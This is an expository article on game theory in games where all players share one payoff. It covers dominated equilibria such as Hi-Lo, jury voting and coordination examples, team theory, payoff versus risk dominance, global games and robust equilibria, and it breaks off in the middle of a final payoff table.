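# Pareto-dominated equilibria and coordination failure in games with identical interests

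## Games with one shared payoff, and why they have worse equilibria

In a common-payoff game (also called an identical-interest game), all players receive the same payoff in every outcome. Two friends who have lost each other in a city and want only to meet are playing one, at least roughly. So are jurors who care only about reaching the correct verdict, and robots trained on a single shared reward. Nobody in such a game can gain at another's expense, so the usual explanation for bad group outcomes, conflicting interests, does not apply. The players can still settle on a combination of choices that is worse for all of them than another, and stay there because no one can improve the outcome by changing their choice alone.

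A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing their own choice alone. One equilibrium Pareto-dominates another if it is better for at least one player and no worse for any. When all players share one payoff, an equilibrium is Pareto-dominated if another equilibrium has a higher payoff.

### Definitions, and the smallest example

A common-payoff game consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a function *u* that assigns one number to every combination of actions. The players choose simultaneously and independently, and each receives the number assigned to the combination they chose. *Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) gives the general definition of a game, in which each player has their own payoff function. A common-payoff game is the special case in which all these functions are the same.

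A combination of actions *a* = (*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) is a Nash equilibrium if no player *i* can raise the shared payoff *u*(*a*) by switching alone from *a*ᵢ to another available action *b*ᵢ.

The standard small example is the Hi-Lo game. Two players each choose High or Low. Each gets 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and 0 otherwise.

| Shared payoff | Player 2: High | Player 2: Low |
|---|---|---|
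| **Player 1: High** | 2 | 0 |
| **Player 1: Low** | 0 | 1 |

Both players choosing High is an equilibrium, because either one switching alone would lower the shared payoff from 2 to 0. Both choosing Low is also an equilibrium, because either one switching alone would lower it from 1 to 0. (Low, Low) is an equilibrium even if both players know the whole table and both prefer (High, High).

### The best combination is an equilibrium, but not only the best

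Any combination of actions *a* that gives the largest value of *u* is an equilibrium. If one player changes action, the result is another combination, and *u* is no larger there. So no player can gain by changing alone, which is the definition of an equilibrium.

A finite common-payoff game has finitely many combinations of actions, so at least one of them gives the highest payoff. That combination is an equilibrium in which nobody randomizes, because no player can gain by switching actions. Randomizing cannot raise the expected payoff above this level, because that payoff is a weighted average of entries in the table and cannot exceed the largest one.

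Every optimum is an equilibrium, but an equilibrium need not be an optimum, as (Low, Low) shows. Xu, Parisini and Malikopoulos (2025) state this point for teams in general in *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals*. Suppose ten players have two actions each. To check that a combination of actions is an equilibrium, one compares it with the ten combinations that differ in a single player's action, but to check that it is the best, one has to compare it with all 1,023 others. The remaining 1,013 involve two or more players changing actions at once, which the definition of Nash equilibrium does not cover.

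The same asymmetry appears in potential games. In these games, players have different payoff functions, but whenever one player changes action, a single function, the potential, changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. Ui (2008) explains in *Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures* that such a game has the same equilibria as the common-payoff game in which everyone receives the potential. A combination of actions that maximizes the potential is therefore an equilibrium, and van Damme notes that there may be others that do not maximize it. Results about which combinations are equilibria in common-payoff games thus carry over to many games of congestion or investment, but results about how good those equilibria are for the players do not.

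An equilibrium in a common-payoff game can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. If the 1 in the Hi-Lo table is replaced with a small positive number ε, both players choosing Low is still an equilibrium, because ε is better than nothing. This equilibrium pays ε/2 times as much as the best one, so with ε at 0.002, the players get a thousandth of what they could have had. Computer scientists call the ratio of the best possible payoff to the best equilibrium payoff the price of stability, and the ratio of the best possible payoff to the worst equilibrium payoff the price of anarchy. In a common-payoff game, the price of stability is always 1, while the price of anarchy has no upper limit.

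A ratio of payoffs is meaningful only when zero stands for something definite, such as no meeting or no output. Adding 100 to every entry leaves each player's incentives unchanged but brings the ratio close to 1.

### Strict equilibria: leaving costs something

Worse equilibria do not all persist for the same reason, and the differences matter for how players might get out of them.

In Hi-Lo, (Low, Low) is a strict equilibrium, meaning that each player's action is the only best reply to the other's. If one player switches to High alone, both players' payoffs immediately fall to zero. To reach (High, High), they must either switch at the same time or receive zero after one switches until the other follows.

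Such an equilibrium survives small mistakes. Suppose a player expects the partner to choose Low but to choose High by mistake with probability δ. High then yields 2δ on average and Low yields 1 − δ, so Low remains the better choice as long as δ is below one third. Trembling-hand perfection, a well-known test for weeding out implausible equilibria, therefore does not help here. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if it is the limit of equilibria in games where every player makes every possible mistake with some small probability. Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean (2014), in *Refinements of Nash equilibrium in potential games*, prove that, under a mild continuity condition, at least one of the combinations that maximize the potential is trembling-hand perfect. This is reassuring about the best equilibrium but does not exclude (Low, Low), which is also trembling-hand perfect.

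### Jurors who ignore the evidence

Other bad equilibria survive because one player changing their action alone makes no difference. Juries are the classic example. Suppose three jurors decide by majority vote whether a defendant is guilty, with guilt and innocence equally likely beforehand. Each juror privately receives a signal, an impression of the evidence that is right 70% of the time, independently of the others' signals. All three want only the correct verdict, so the shared payoff is the probability that the verdict is correct. An "action" in this game is a rule for how to vote after each signal.

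If all three vote honestly, the verdict is correct when at least two signals are right. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The verdict is therefore correct with probability 0.784, compared with 0.7 for any one of them deciding alone.

Now suppose all three jurors vote "guilty" whatever they saw. The verdict is always "guilty", and it is correct half the time. No juror can do better by paying attention to their own signal, because the other two votes already make a majority. Any vote is therefore a best reply, including "guilty", so the three jurors are in equilibrium at 50% accuracy. This equilibrium would still exist, with the same accuracy, if each signal were right 99% of the time.

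This equilibrium is much easier to escape than the one in Hi-Lo, because the jurors can switch to honest voting one at a time without ever lowering their shared payoff. If one juror votes honestly, the verdict is still correct 50% of the time. If a second does too, the defendant goes free only when both honest jurors see signs of innocence, and accuracy rises to 70%. When all three vote honestly, it reaches 78.4%. Accidental votes also favour honest voting. If there is a small chance that one of the other two will vote "innocent" by accident, a juror's vote occasionally decides the case, and it is then better to follow the evidence.

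Honest voting is an equilibrium in this example because the numbers are symmetric. A juror's vote matters only when the other two disagree, and then their signals cancel out, so the juror's own signal is the best guide. Austen-Smith and Banks, in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, showed that honest voting by everyone need not be rational even when all voters share the preference for a correct decision.

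Now suppose a guilty defendant produces a "guilty" signal 90% of the time, but an innocent one produces an "innocent" signal only 60% of the time. Taken alone, a "guilty" signal still makes guilt more likely. But a juror's vote matters only when the other two split, and if those two vote honestly, a split means one has a "guilty" signal and the other an "innocent" one. If the juror's own signal is "guilty", the three signals are two "guilty" and one "innocent". For any given order of jurors, that pattern has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 if the defendant is guilty and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096 if innocent. Innocence is more likely, so the juror should vote "innocent" despite their own signal. When all three vote honestly, they reach the right verdict 81% of the time. If one always votes "innocent" and the other two vote honestly, this rises to 82.5%, the best the three can do under majority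 rule without talking to one another.

That result seems to pose a problem for the Condorcet jury theorem, the eighteenth-century argument that a majority of reasonably informed voters is more likely to be right than any one of them, and becomes almost certain to be right as their number grows. The usual proofs assume honest voting. If honest voting is not an equilibrium, rational voters may lose this advantage of majority rule.

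McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, showed that whenever honest voting gives good decisions, some equilibrium gives decisions at least as good. The argument is the same three-sentence proof as before. Voters with a common preference are playing a common-payoff game in which each chooses a voting rule. The best profile of rules does at least as well as honest voting, and it is an equilibrium because no voter can raise the shared payoff by deviating from it. In the example with lopsided signals, the profile with one juror who always votes "innocent" is such an equilibrium.

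The argument requires few assumptions, which has made it useful to others. Peleg and Zamir (2010), in *Extending the Condorcet Jury Theorem to a general dependent jury*, allow the jurors' information to be correlated in any way. They need only find voting rules under which the theorem's conclusion holds as the jury grows, whether or not these rules form an equilibrium, because McLennan's result then supplies an equilibrium that also satisfies the conclusion. The argument shows that a good equilibrium exists but does not single it out, since the three jurors who always vote "guilty" are also in equilibrium.

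### Players who toss coins

Another kind of bad equilibrium involves chance. Two repair crews who can't communicate must each choose between a north site and a south site. Both get 1 if they choose different sites and 0 if they choose the same one. Each of the two ways to split up is an equilibrium with a payoff of 1. If each crew instead tosses a fair coin, they split up half the time, for an expected payoff of ½. This is also an equilibrium, because the other crew's coin toss makes north and south equally good, so neither crew can do better by changing its strategy alone.

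To do better than the coin toss, the crews need some way to settle which of them goes north, because each of the good equilibria assigns them different directions. If they have none and are bound to reason alike (identical copies of one program are an extreme case), each goes north with the same probability *p*. They then split up with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most ½. The coin toss reaches that maximum, so symmetric play cannot do better.

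The loss grows quickly with the number of players. If *n* crews must cover *n* sites, one each, and every crew picks a site at random, they succeed with probability *n*!/*nⁿ*. That is ½ for two crews, a little over 9% for four, and about 1 in 2,756 for ten. Assigning the sites in advance would succeed every time.

Hi-Lo also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each player chooses High with probability one third. Each player then expects ⅔ from either action, which is worse than the payoff when both choose Low. There is also less reason to take this equilibrium seriously, since Hi-Lo does not require the players to behave differently. It is unstable too, because if one player chooses High with probability slightly above one third, High becomes the better choice for the other.

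### Team theory: when person by person is good enough

Economists and control engineers came to the same problem from a different starting point. In the 1950s Jacob Marschak began to model organizations as teams, and he and Roy Radner developed the idea into a 1972 book. Radner (2018) defines a team as a group whose members have common interests and beliefs, control different decisions, and may act on different information. According to Ui, Marschak and Radner thought that many interesting features of organizations come from differences in what people do and know, so they studied those differences and set aside differences in goals. In game-theoretic terms, a team is a common-payoff game with private information, like the jury.

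Team theory has its own terms for the two conditions above. Strategies are *team-optimal* if no other combination does better, and *person-by-person optimal* if no member can do better by changing strategy alone. Yüksel and Saldi (2016), in *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions*, treat person-by-person optimality and Nash equilibrium as synonyms.

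The weaker condition, person-by-person optimality, is easier to work with in practice because the search can proceed one member at a time. Finding a team optimum means searching over all members' decision rules at once, which is often infeasible. De Waal and van Schuppen (2000), in *A Class of Team Problems with Discrete Action Spaces*, point out that a theorem linking the two conditions is therefore useful both for proving that a given strategy is optimal and for deciding how to look for one.

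Radner proved such a theorem in 1962. Suppose that actions are real numbers, that in every state of the world the shared payoff is differentiable and jointly concave in all the actions, that the expected payoff is bounded above, and that a technical condition keeps it finite near the strategies in question. (A function is concave if the straight line between any two points on its graph never rises above the graph.) Then any strategies that satisfy every member's first-order condition, so that no member gains from a slight adjustment, are team-optimal. Krainak, Speyer and Marcus later weakened the technical condition. If the payoff is also quadratic and strictly concave, with curvature that is the same in every state, and the signals and unknowns are jointly normally distributed, the optimum is unique and each member's action is a linear function of the signal received.

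Without private information the reason is easy to see. A concave, differentiable function lies on or below its tangent plane at every point. For any alternative combination *b*,

*u*(*b*) ≤ *u*(*a*) + Σᵢ (∂*u*/∂*a*ᵢ)(*b*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ).

If *a* is person-by-person optimal, no term in the sum can be positive, because otherwise some player *i* could gain by moving slightly towards *b*ᵢ. Hence *u*(*b*) ≤ *u*(*a*). To a first approximation, a joint move changes the payoff by the sum of the changes from the individual moves, and concavity ensures that the actual gain cannot exceed that sum.

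Hi-Lo has exactly such a bonus. Let *x* and *y* be the probabilities with which the two players choose High. The expected payoff is

*u*(*x*, *y*) = 2*xy* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*) = 1 − *x* − *y* + 3*xy*.

This function is smooth and linear in each player's own variable, hence concave in each, but it is not jointly concave. Along the diagonal *x* = *y* = *t* it equals 1 − 2*t* + 3*t*², which falls from 1 at *t* = 0 to ⅔ at *t* = ⅓, then rises to 2 at *t* = 1. These three points are the equilibria, and only the last is team-optimal. Joint concavity fails because of the cross term 3*xy*, which makes one player's gain from High depend on what the other does. In any two-by-two common-payoff game, a nonzero cross term rules out joint concavity, so Radner's condition holds only where the players' choices do not interact and there is nothing to coordinate.

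A game with a concave shared payoff can still have worse equilibria if the payoff is not smooth. Suppose two people choose effort levels *x* and *y* between 0 and 1, and both receive min(*x*, *y*) − (*x* + *y*)/4. This function is concave but has a kink along the line *x* = *y*. From a matched level, raising effort alone increases the subtracted term but not the minimum, and lowering it alone reduces the minimum by more than the subtracted term. Every matched pair of efforts is therefore a strict equilibrium, from (0, 0), where the payoff is 0, to (1, 1), where it is ½.

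A game with a smooth, concave shared payoff can still have suboptimal equilibria if the players can move only in steps. Suppose two technicians each set a dial, and their shared payoff is −20(*x* − *y*)² − (*x* + *y* − 6)². If the dials turn freely, the only equilibrium is the optimum at (3, 3), which pays 0. If the dials can be set only to whole numbers, (0, 0) is also an equilibrium. It pays −36, and a technician who moves alone to 1 lowers the payoff to −45, because a full step puts the dials too far apart. De Waal and van Schuppen were motivated by a practical case of this kind, in which computers on a network must decide whether to run a task locally or send it elsewhere. Radner's theorem does not apply there because each task must go to one machine or another. They introduced to team theory an existing counterpart of convexity for whole numbers, called multimodularity. Even for the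 small class of two-person teams they studied, multimodularity does not guarantee a single person-by-person optimum, but it does provide a way to search among these optima for the best one.

### Agreeing on the best outcome is not sharing a payoff

Writers sometimes use "common interest" for games in which the players merely agree about which outcome is best. The most famous is the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose between stag and hare. If both hunt stag, each gets 4. A hunter who goes after hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets 0. Both hunters rank joint stag hunting first, and as in Hi-Lo, there are two strict equilibria, one of which is better for both players.

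The stag hunt is not a common-payoff game, because the hunters' payoffs differ when they fail to match. The one who hunts stag alone gets 0, while the one who hunts hare gets 3. Hunting hare therefore protects a hunter if the other chooses differently. Neither player in Hi-Lo can protect themselves this way, because a mismatch gives both the same payoff.

This stag hunt has a potential of 1 when both hunt stag, 3 when both hunt hare and 0 otherwise, so it has the same equilibria as a Hi-Lo game in which *hare* is the high option. Players have the same incentives to deviate in both games, but the ranking of the equilibria is reversed, which is connected with what game theorists call risk dominance. Evidence that people fail to reach the better equilibrium in a stag hunt therefore does not necessarily apply to players who share a payoff.

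### Two things called coordination failure

The phrase "coordination failure" covers both miscoordination and settling on a dominated equilibrium. In miscoordination, the players' actions do not fit together, as when one chooses High and the other Low, and they have reached no equilibrium. In a dominated equilibrium, the players' actions do fit together, as when both choose Low, but another equilibrium would pay more. Players who miscoordinate get 0 and can see that something went wrong, but players at (Low, Low) get 1 every time and may have no sign of a problem if they see only their own results. Trying to leave a dominated equilibrium can also cause miscoordination, because players who switch from Low to High one at a time will get 0 until both have switched.

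The repair crews show why it helps to specify whether one means a dominated equilibrium or miscoordination. Their coin tosses form a dominated equilibrium, since neither crew can improve on a fair coin while the other uses one. On any given day, there is an even chance that the crews miscoordinate by turning up at the same site.

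## Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Hi-Lo has two strict equilibria, and both pass the standard tests for weeding out implausible equilibria. Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens, who devised one of the most demanding tests in 1986, declined to choose between the two. As Milchtaich (2023) recalls in *Rooted Potential and Static Stability in Games*, they thought the choice had to do with bargaining before the game, not with the game itself. In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten instead tried to pick a single equilibrium in every game from its mathematical structure alone, using two criteria.

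An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. In a game with two players, two actions each and two strict equilibria, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating alone.

The two criteria can select different equilibria. In a variant of the earlier stag hunt, two hunters who both go after hare get in each other's way, so each gets 2 instead of 3.

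| Payoffs (hunter 1, hunter 2) | Hunter 2: Stag | Hunter 2: Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunter 1: Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunter 1: Hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

(Stag, Stag) is the payoff-dominant equilibrium. A hunter who leaves it alone loses 1, and a hunter who leaves (Hare, Hare) alone loses 2. The product of the two hunters' losses is 1 at (Stag, Stag) and 4 at (Hare, Hare), so (Hare, Hare) is risk-dominant. Hunting stag is worthwhile only for a hunter who is more than two-thirds sure that the other will do the same. In a symmetric game like this one, the risk-dominant action is the better one against a partner who is equally likely to choose either action. Against that partner, hunting stag earns 2 on average and hunting hare earns 2.5.

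Harsanyi and Selten derived the rule of multiplying the losses from four axioms. First, exactly one of three verdicts must hold (one equilibrium dominates, the other does, or they tie). Second, the verdict must be a tie if the game is symmetric and the players want opposite equilibria. Third, making an equilibrium more attractive to one player must never count against it. Fourth, two games in which the same actions are best against the same beliefs must get the same verdict. Payoff dominance violates the fourth axiom, which is the only reason it conflicts with risk dominance in the stag hunt.

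### Harsanyi changes his mind

Where the criteria disagreed, Harsanyi and Selten put payoff dominance first. They argued that risk matters to players who are unsure what the others will do, and that if one equilibrium is best for everyone, rational players have no reason to be unsure. Gold and Colman (2018) report in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* that Harsanyi and Selten acknowledged their principle was an unsatisfactory and temporary workaround.

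Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, objected that the principle came close to postulating collective rationality, when a satisfactory theory would start from individual decisions. They also doubted that the payoff-dominant choice is always appealing. For example, they believed many people would hesitate to take a bet that wins $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and loses $90,000 if the stranger declines, even if they could talk to the stranger beforehand.

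Robert Aumann explained in 1990 why talking might not help. Whatever a hunter intends to hunt, he wants the other to hunt stag, because that raises his own payoff from 0 to 4 if he hunts stag and from 2 to 3 if he hunts hare. He would therefore promise to hunt stag in either case, so the listener cannot learn from the promise what he intends to do. Harsanyi and Selten discussed this argument in the postscript to their book and kept their ranking. Gold and Colman report that by 1995 the argument had persuaded Harsanyi to abandon the payoff-dominance principle.

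Harsanyi (1995) set out his replacement in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*. The theory measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, uses these measures to estimate a theoretical probability that each equilibrium will emerge, and selects the most probable one.

Aumann's argument does not apply to Hi-Lo. A player who intends to choose Low wants the other to choose Low too, since both get nothing if their choices differ, and so has no reason to announce High. Harsanyi's reason for giving up payoff dominance therefore does not carry over to this game. In two-player games with two actions each and a shared payoff, payoff dominance and risk dominance always select the same equilibrium, so it hardly matters which criterion one adopts.

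### Two players, two actions: no conflict

Suppose two players share a payoff of *a* if both choose A and *b* if both choose B, with *a* > *b*. If their choices differ, they share a payoff of *c* or *d*, depending on who chooses A. Both *c* and *d* are less than *b*, which makes (B, B) a strict equilibrium.

From (A, A), one player's deviation leads to the mismatch that pays *c* and the other's to the one that pays *d*. The losses are *a* − *c* and *a* − *d*. From (B, B), the deviations lead to the same two mismatches, and the losses are *b* − *c* and *b* − *d*. Because *a* > *b*, each loss at (A, A) is larger than its counterpart at (B, B), and all four are positive. Hence

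(*a* − *c*)(*a* − *d*) > (*b* − *c*)(*b* − *d*),

and the better equilibrium is also risk-dominant.

In Hi-Lo, the products of the deviation losses are 4 and 1. The proof works because deviations from either equilibrium lead to the same mismatched outcomes, so players lose more by deviating from the better one. In the stag hunt, by contrast, a hunter who deviates from (Stag, Stag) gets 3, while one who deviates from (Hare, Hare) gets 0.

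Despite this result, the better action can still look risky to one of the players. Suppose both players get 10 at (A, A), 9 at (B, B), 0 if only player 1 chooses A, and 8 if only player 2 does. Player 1 should choose A only if more than 9/11 (82%) sure that player 2 will, whereas player 2 needs to be only more than 1/11 (9%) sure that player 1 will. The product rule favours (A, A) by 20 to 9, because player 2's strong reason to choose A outweighs player 1's reason for caution. But if player 1 has no idea what player 2 will do and treats the two actions as equally likely, B has an expected payoff of 8.5 and A only 5.

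### Where the stag hunt's conflict comes from

Each payoff in the stag hunt includes a part that depends only on what the other hunter does. This part is 3 if the other hunter hunts stag, since a hunter then gets at least 3 from either action, and 0 if the other hunter hunts hare. Neither hunter can change this part of their own payoff, so it doesn't affect which action is better for them. Subtracting it leaves the following game.

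| Payoff to both after removing the gift | Hunter 2: Stag | Hunter 2: Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunter 1: Stag** | 1 | 0 |
| **Hunter 1: Hare** | 0 | 2 |

This is the stag hunt's potential and, as with the earlier version of the hunt, it is a Hi-Lo game with hare as the high option. Risk dominance depends only on incentives, so it picks hare both here and in the original game. The conflict between the criteria comes entirely from the gifts, the part of the payoffs that the players do not share, which make (Stag, Stag) better overall. Each hunter receives 1 from the common-payoff part and 3 from the partner at (Stag, Stag), compared with 2 from the common-payoff part and nothing from the partner at (Hare, Hare).

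Milchtaich makes the same point from the opposite direction with two games. Player 1 chooses T or B and player 2 chooses L or R.

| Payoffs (player 1, player 2) | T, L | T, R | B, L | B, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Game I** | 3, 3 | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **Game II** | 0, 0 | 0, −3 | −3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Potential of both games** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In game I, (T, L) is better for both players, and B and R are the safe actions, which pay 0 whatever the other player does. In game II, (B, R) is better for both, and T and L are the safe actions. For any belief about the other player, the difference in expected payoff between a player's two actions is the same in both games. The same equilibrium, (T, L), is therefore risk-dominant in both, but it is payoff-dominant only in game I.

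Milchtaich uses the potential to distinguish the best equilibrium of a common-payoff game. When players move one at a time from one combination of actions to another, the overall incentive to follow that path is the sum of the changes in payoff that each mover experiences. From (B, R) to (T, L), in either game, the first mover loses 1 and the second gains 3, for a total of 2. Milchtaich calls a combination globally stable if the total is negative for every path away from it. In a game with a potential, only a unique maximum of the potential is globally stable, so in a common-payoff game only a unique best combination is. However, the definition only sums gains and losses, so the first mover from (B, R) still has to accept an immediate loss.

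### Three players bring the conflict back

With more than two players, some mismatches are closer to one equilibrium and some to another, so the two-by-two proof no longer works. Suppose three players each choose A or B, and their shared payoff depends only on how many choose B.

| Number of players choosing B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared payoff** | 10 | 0 | 4 | 9 |

Everyone choosing A is a strict equilibrium, since one player switching to B lowers the payoff from 10 to 0. Everyone choosing B is also a strict equilibrium, since one player switching to A lowers the payoff from 9 to 4. Neither of the mixed groups is in equilibrium.

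Suppose a player doesn't know what the other two will do and treats each as equally likely to choose A or B, independently. Then neither chooses B with probability ¼, one does with probability ½, and both do with probability ¼. Choosing A earns an expected 10/4 + 0/2 + 4/4 = 3.5, and choosing B earns 0/4 + 4/2 + 9/4 = 4.25. The test that identified the risk-dominant action in symmetric two-player games therefore selects B here, even though B belongs to the worse equilibrium. Everyone receives the same payoff, so a gift cannot explain this result. It arises because a single player choosing B reduces the group's payoff from 10 to 0 when the others choose A, and the chance that exactly one of the other two players chooses B is ½. Random mistakes push these players towards B for a similar reason.

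A player with no idea what the others will do might instead treat every *number* of B-choosers among them (none, one or two) as equally likely. The expected payoff is then (10 + 0 + 4)/3 = 4.67 from A and (0 + 4 + 9)/3 = 4.33 from B, so A is better. The two assumptions coincide in a two-player game, because there is only one other player to count, but in a three-player game they give different probabilities that the other two players choose differently from each other.

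The belief that every number is equally likely always favours the better of the two uniform outcomes. Write *u*(*k*) for the shared payoff when *k* of the *n* players choose B. A player who switches from A to B while *k* others are choosing B changes the payoff by *u*(*k* + 1) − *u*(*k*). Averaging over all values of *k* from 0 to *n* − 1, everything cancels except the two ends, and the expected gain from choosing B is

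[*u*(*n*) − *u*(0)] / *n*.

In the example this is (9 − 10)/3, or −⅓. The intermediate payoffs cancel, however low they are. Yildiz (2024) states the corresponding fact for potential games in the lecture slides *Potential Games*: when an action becomes more attractive as more players take it, the uniform outcome with the highest potential is the one whose action is the best response to this belief.

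Harsanyi and Selten had their own test of risk dominance for larger groups. Each player believes that the others will either all choose A or all choose B, assigns a private probability to each case, and picks the best reply. An outside observer does not know these probabilities and treats every value as equally likely. In the three-player game, A is the best reply for any player who assigns "all A" a probability above ⅓, so the observer expects each player to choose A with probability ⅔. If the other two players independently choose A with that probability, A earns 4.89 on average and B earns 2.78. By this test A risk-dominates B, so payoff dominance and risk dominance no longer conflict.

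It reappears if the payoffs are 10, 8, 0 and 9 instead of 10, 0, 4 and 9. A player now needs to be 82% sure of "all A" before choosing it, and the observer expects each player to choose A with probability only 2/11. Given that expectation, B has the higher expected payoff, 6.29 to 2.71. In the test with independent even odds, A now has the higher expected payoff, 6.5 to 4.25. So each test selects the worse equilibrium in one of the two games, where the other test selects the better one.

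Van Damme and Carlsson compared such tests for stag hunts of any size. In their simplest case, the risky action pays 1 if everyone takes it and 0 otherwise, while the safe action always pays *x*. The table gives the highest *x* at which each test selects the risky action. The last row shows Werner Güth's proposal, which reduces the group to two representative players.

| Test | 2 players | 3 players | 10 players |
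|---|---|---|---|
| Every number of others equally likely | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Each other player equally likely to do either | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.002 |
| Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Güth's two representatives | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

"Risk dominance" has one meaning for two players with two actions and several for larger groups. Whether it conflicts with payoff dominance in a common-payoff game depends on the definition used. If every mismatch gives a payoff of zero, as in a many-player Hi-Lo game, all these definitions select the better equilibrium. Conflicts can arise when partial matches have nonzero payoffs.

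### Global games: small errors about the payoffs

Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme wanted to derive a belief rather than assume one, as all these tests do. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993), they supposed that the players do not know exactly which game they are in. The payoffs are drawn at random from a range, and each player observes them with a small error. Carlsson and van Damme proved that, for two players with two actions each, only the risk-dominant equilibrium remains as the errors shrink to zero.

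A modified stag hunt illustrates this reasoning. When both hunters hunt hare, each gets an unknown *x* instead of 2, and a lone hare hunter gets *x* + 1 instead of 3. At *x* = 2 this is the game above. If *x* is above 3, hunting hare is better whatever the other hunter does, and if *x* is below 0, hunting stag is. Each hunter sees *x* with a tiny error. Before seeing it, each considers all values in a range from below 0 to above 3 equally likely.

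A hunter who sees a value above 3 by more than the possible error hunts hare. If a hunter sees a value right at that border, the other hunter is as likely to have seen a higher value as a lower one, so the chance that the other hunts hare is at least one half. Stag then earns at most 2 and hare about 3.5, so the hunter chooses hare at this value and, by the same reasoning, at values slightly below it. This lowers the border, and the argument repeats until the border reaches *x* = 1.5, where stag and hare are equally good against a partner who is equally likely to hunt either. The same argument from below, starting with values at which stag is clearly better, also stops at 1.5. At *x* = 2, therefore, both hunters hunt hare, although both know almost exactly what the payoffs are and that hunting stag together would be better.

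In a common-payoff game with two players and two actions, the same kind of reasoning leads to the better equilibrium, because that equilibrium is also risk-dominant.

For larger groups, the errors also determine which kind of ignorance about the others is relevant. Suppose a player sees a value exactly at the border, and the others take one action if they see less and the other action if they see more. The player's error is equally likely to have any rank in the group, from smallest to largest, so the number of others who see a value above the border is equally likely to be anything from zero to all of them. In their paper on stag hunts, van Damme and Carlsson proved that this belief determines what all the players do. Yildiz presents a more general result for potential games in which the players' actions reinforce one another and extreme conditions make one action clearly best. As the errors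 vanish, play in these games settles on a maximum of the potential. With small errors of this kind, the players in the three-player game choose A.

This is good news for players who share a payoff, but it rests on strong assumptions. The players have to carry out a long chain of reasoning about what others would do in situations far from the actual one. Van Damme and Carlsson conceded that Rousseau, who first told the story of the stag hunt, credited his hunters with much less reasoning and described them as giving no thought even to the next day.

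The errors must also concern something that all the players observe. Van Damme and Carlsson describe a variant in which each hunter has a small, independent chance of coming across a tempting hare. If temptation is rare enough, hunting stag unless tempted is an equilibrium even when the ordinary alternative is nearly as good as a share of the stag. Harsanyi proved in 1973 that practically every equilibrium survives small independent disturbances of this sort. Van Damme and Carlsson conclude that the appropriate kind of uncertainty depends on the situation.

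### Which equilibria survive every small doubt?

In 1997, Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris studied whether players would still behave as an equilibrium predicts if there were a small probability that some of them had different payoffs from those the analyst assumes. They called an equilibrium robust if every such nearby game, whatever the players know about each other's information, has an equilibrium in which they almost always behave as in the original one. This requirement is so demanding that some games have a single strict equilibrium that is not robust.

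One of Kajii and Morris's sufficient conditions for robustness uses *p*-dominance, which extends risk dominance to games with many actions and comes from *p-Dominance and Belief Potential* (Shin, Rob and Morris, 1995). An equilibrium is *p*-dominant if each player's action is a best reply whenever that player gives probability at least *p* to all the others playing their equilibrium actions. The *p* may differ between players. Kajii and Morris proved that the equilibrium is robust if these probabilities sum to less than 1. In Hi-Lo, the threshold for choosing High is one third for each player, so the sum is ⅔ and (High, High) is robust. In the three-player game, the threshold for choosing A is also one third, so the sum is exactly 1 and the condition is not met.

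Ui (1998) shows in *Robust Equilibria of Potential Games* that if a single combination of actions maximizes the potential, it is robust. The result uses a slightly restricted set of nearby games, in which the rare players with unusual payoffs must be "committed", meaning that one action is best for them whatever anyone else does. In a common-payoff game the shared payoff is itself a potential, so a unique best combination is always robust in this sense.

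The proof extends the argument that the best combination is an equilibrium. Let ε be the probability that at least one player is committed. Among all plans in which committed players take their fixed action, one has the highest average value of the original shared payoff *u*. If an ordinary player could gain by departing from this plan, the departure would raise the average above its maximum, which is impossible, so the plan is an equilibrium of the nearby game.

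How often do the players end up at the best combination under this plan? Call the probability π. Let *u*₁ be the best payoff in the table, *u*₂ the second best and *u*₀ the worst. The plan averages at most π*u*₁ + (1 − π)*u*₂. It must do at least as well as the simple plan in which all ordinary players go for the best combination, which averages at least (1 − ε)*u*₁ + ε*u*₀. Putting the two together gives

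π ≥ 1 − ε(*u*₁ − *u*₀)/(*u*₁ − *u*₂).

The bound is 1 − 2ε for Hi-Lo and 1 − 10ε for the three-player game. If committed players are present 1% of the time, the best combination occurs at least 98% of the time in Hi-Lo and 90% in the three-player game. The guarantee weakens as the second-best outcome gets closer to the best. If the payoff when everyone chooses B were 9.9 instead of 9, the bound would be 1 − 100ε, which guarantees nothing once ε reaches 1%.

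Ui's theorem guarantees only that each nearby game has at least one equilibrium close to the best combination, and the same nearby game may have others. For example, (Low, Low) remains an equilibrium of Hi-Lo when committed players never occur. The theorem also doesn't settle whether another equilibrium of the original game is robust. In Hi-Lo no other equilibrium is, because (High, High) strictly passes Kajii and Morris's test, and they proved that an equilibrium that does so is the only robust one. No pattern of rare doubts will dislodge (High, High). Some pattern will dislodge (Low, Low), but players at that equilibrium may not be facing those doubts. The theorem does not apply when two combinations tie for best, as they do for the repair crews who must go to different sites.

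Ui illustrates what the theorem adds with a common-payoff game for two players.

| Shared payoff | Player 2: a | Player 2: b | Player 2: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: a** | 4 | 2 | 0 |
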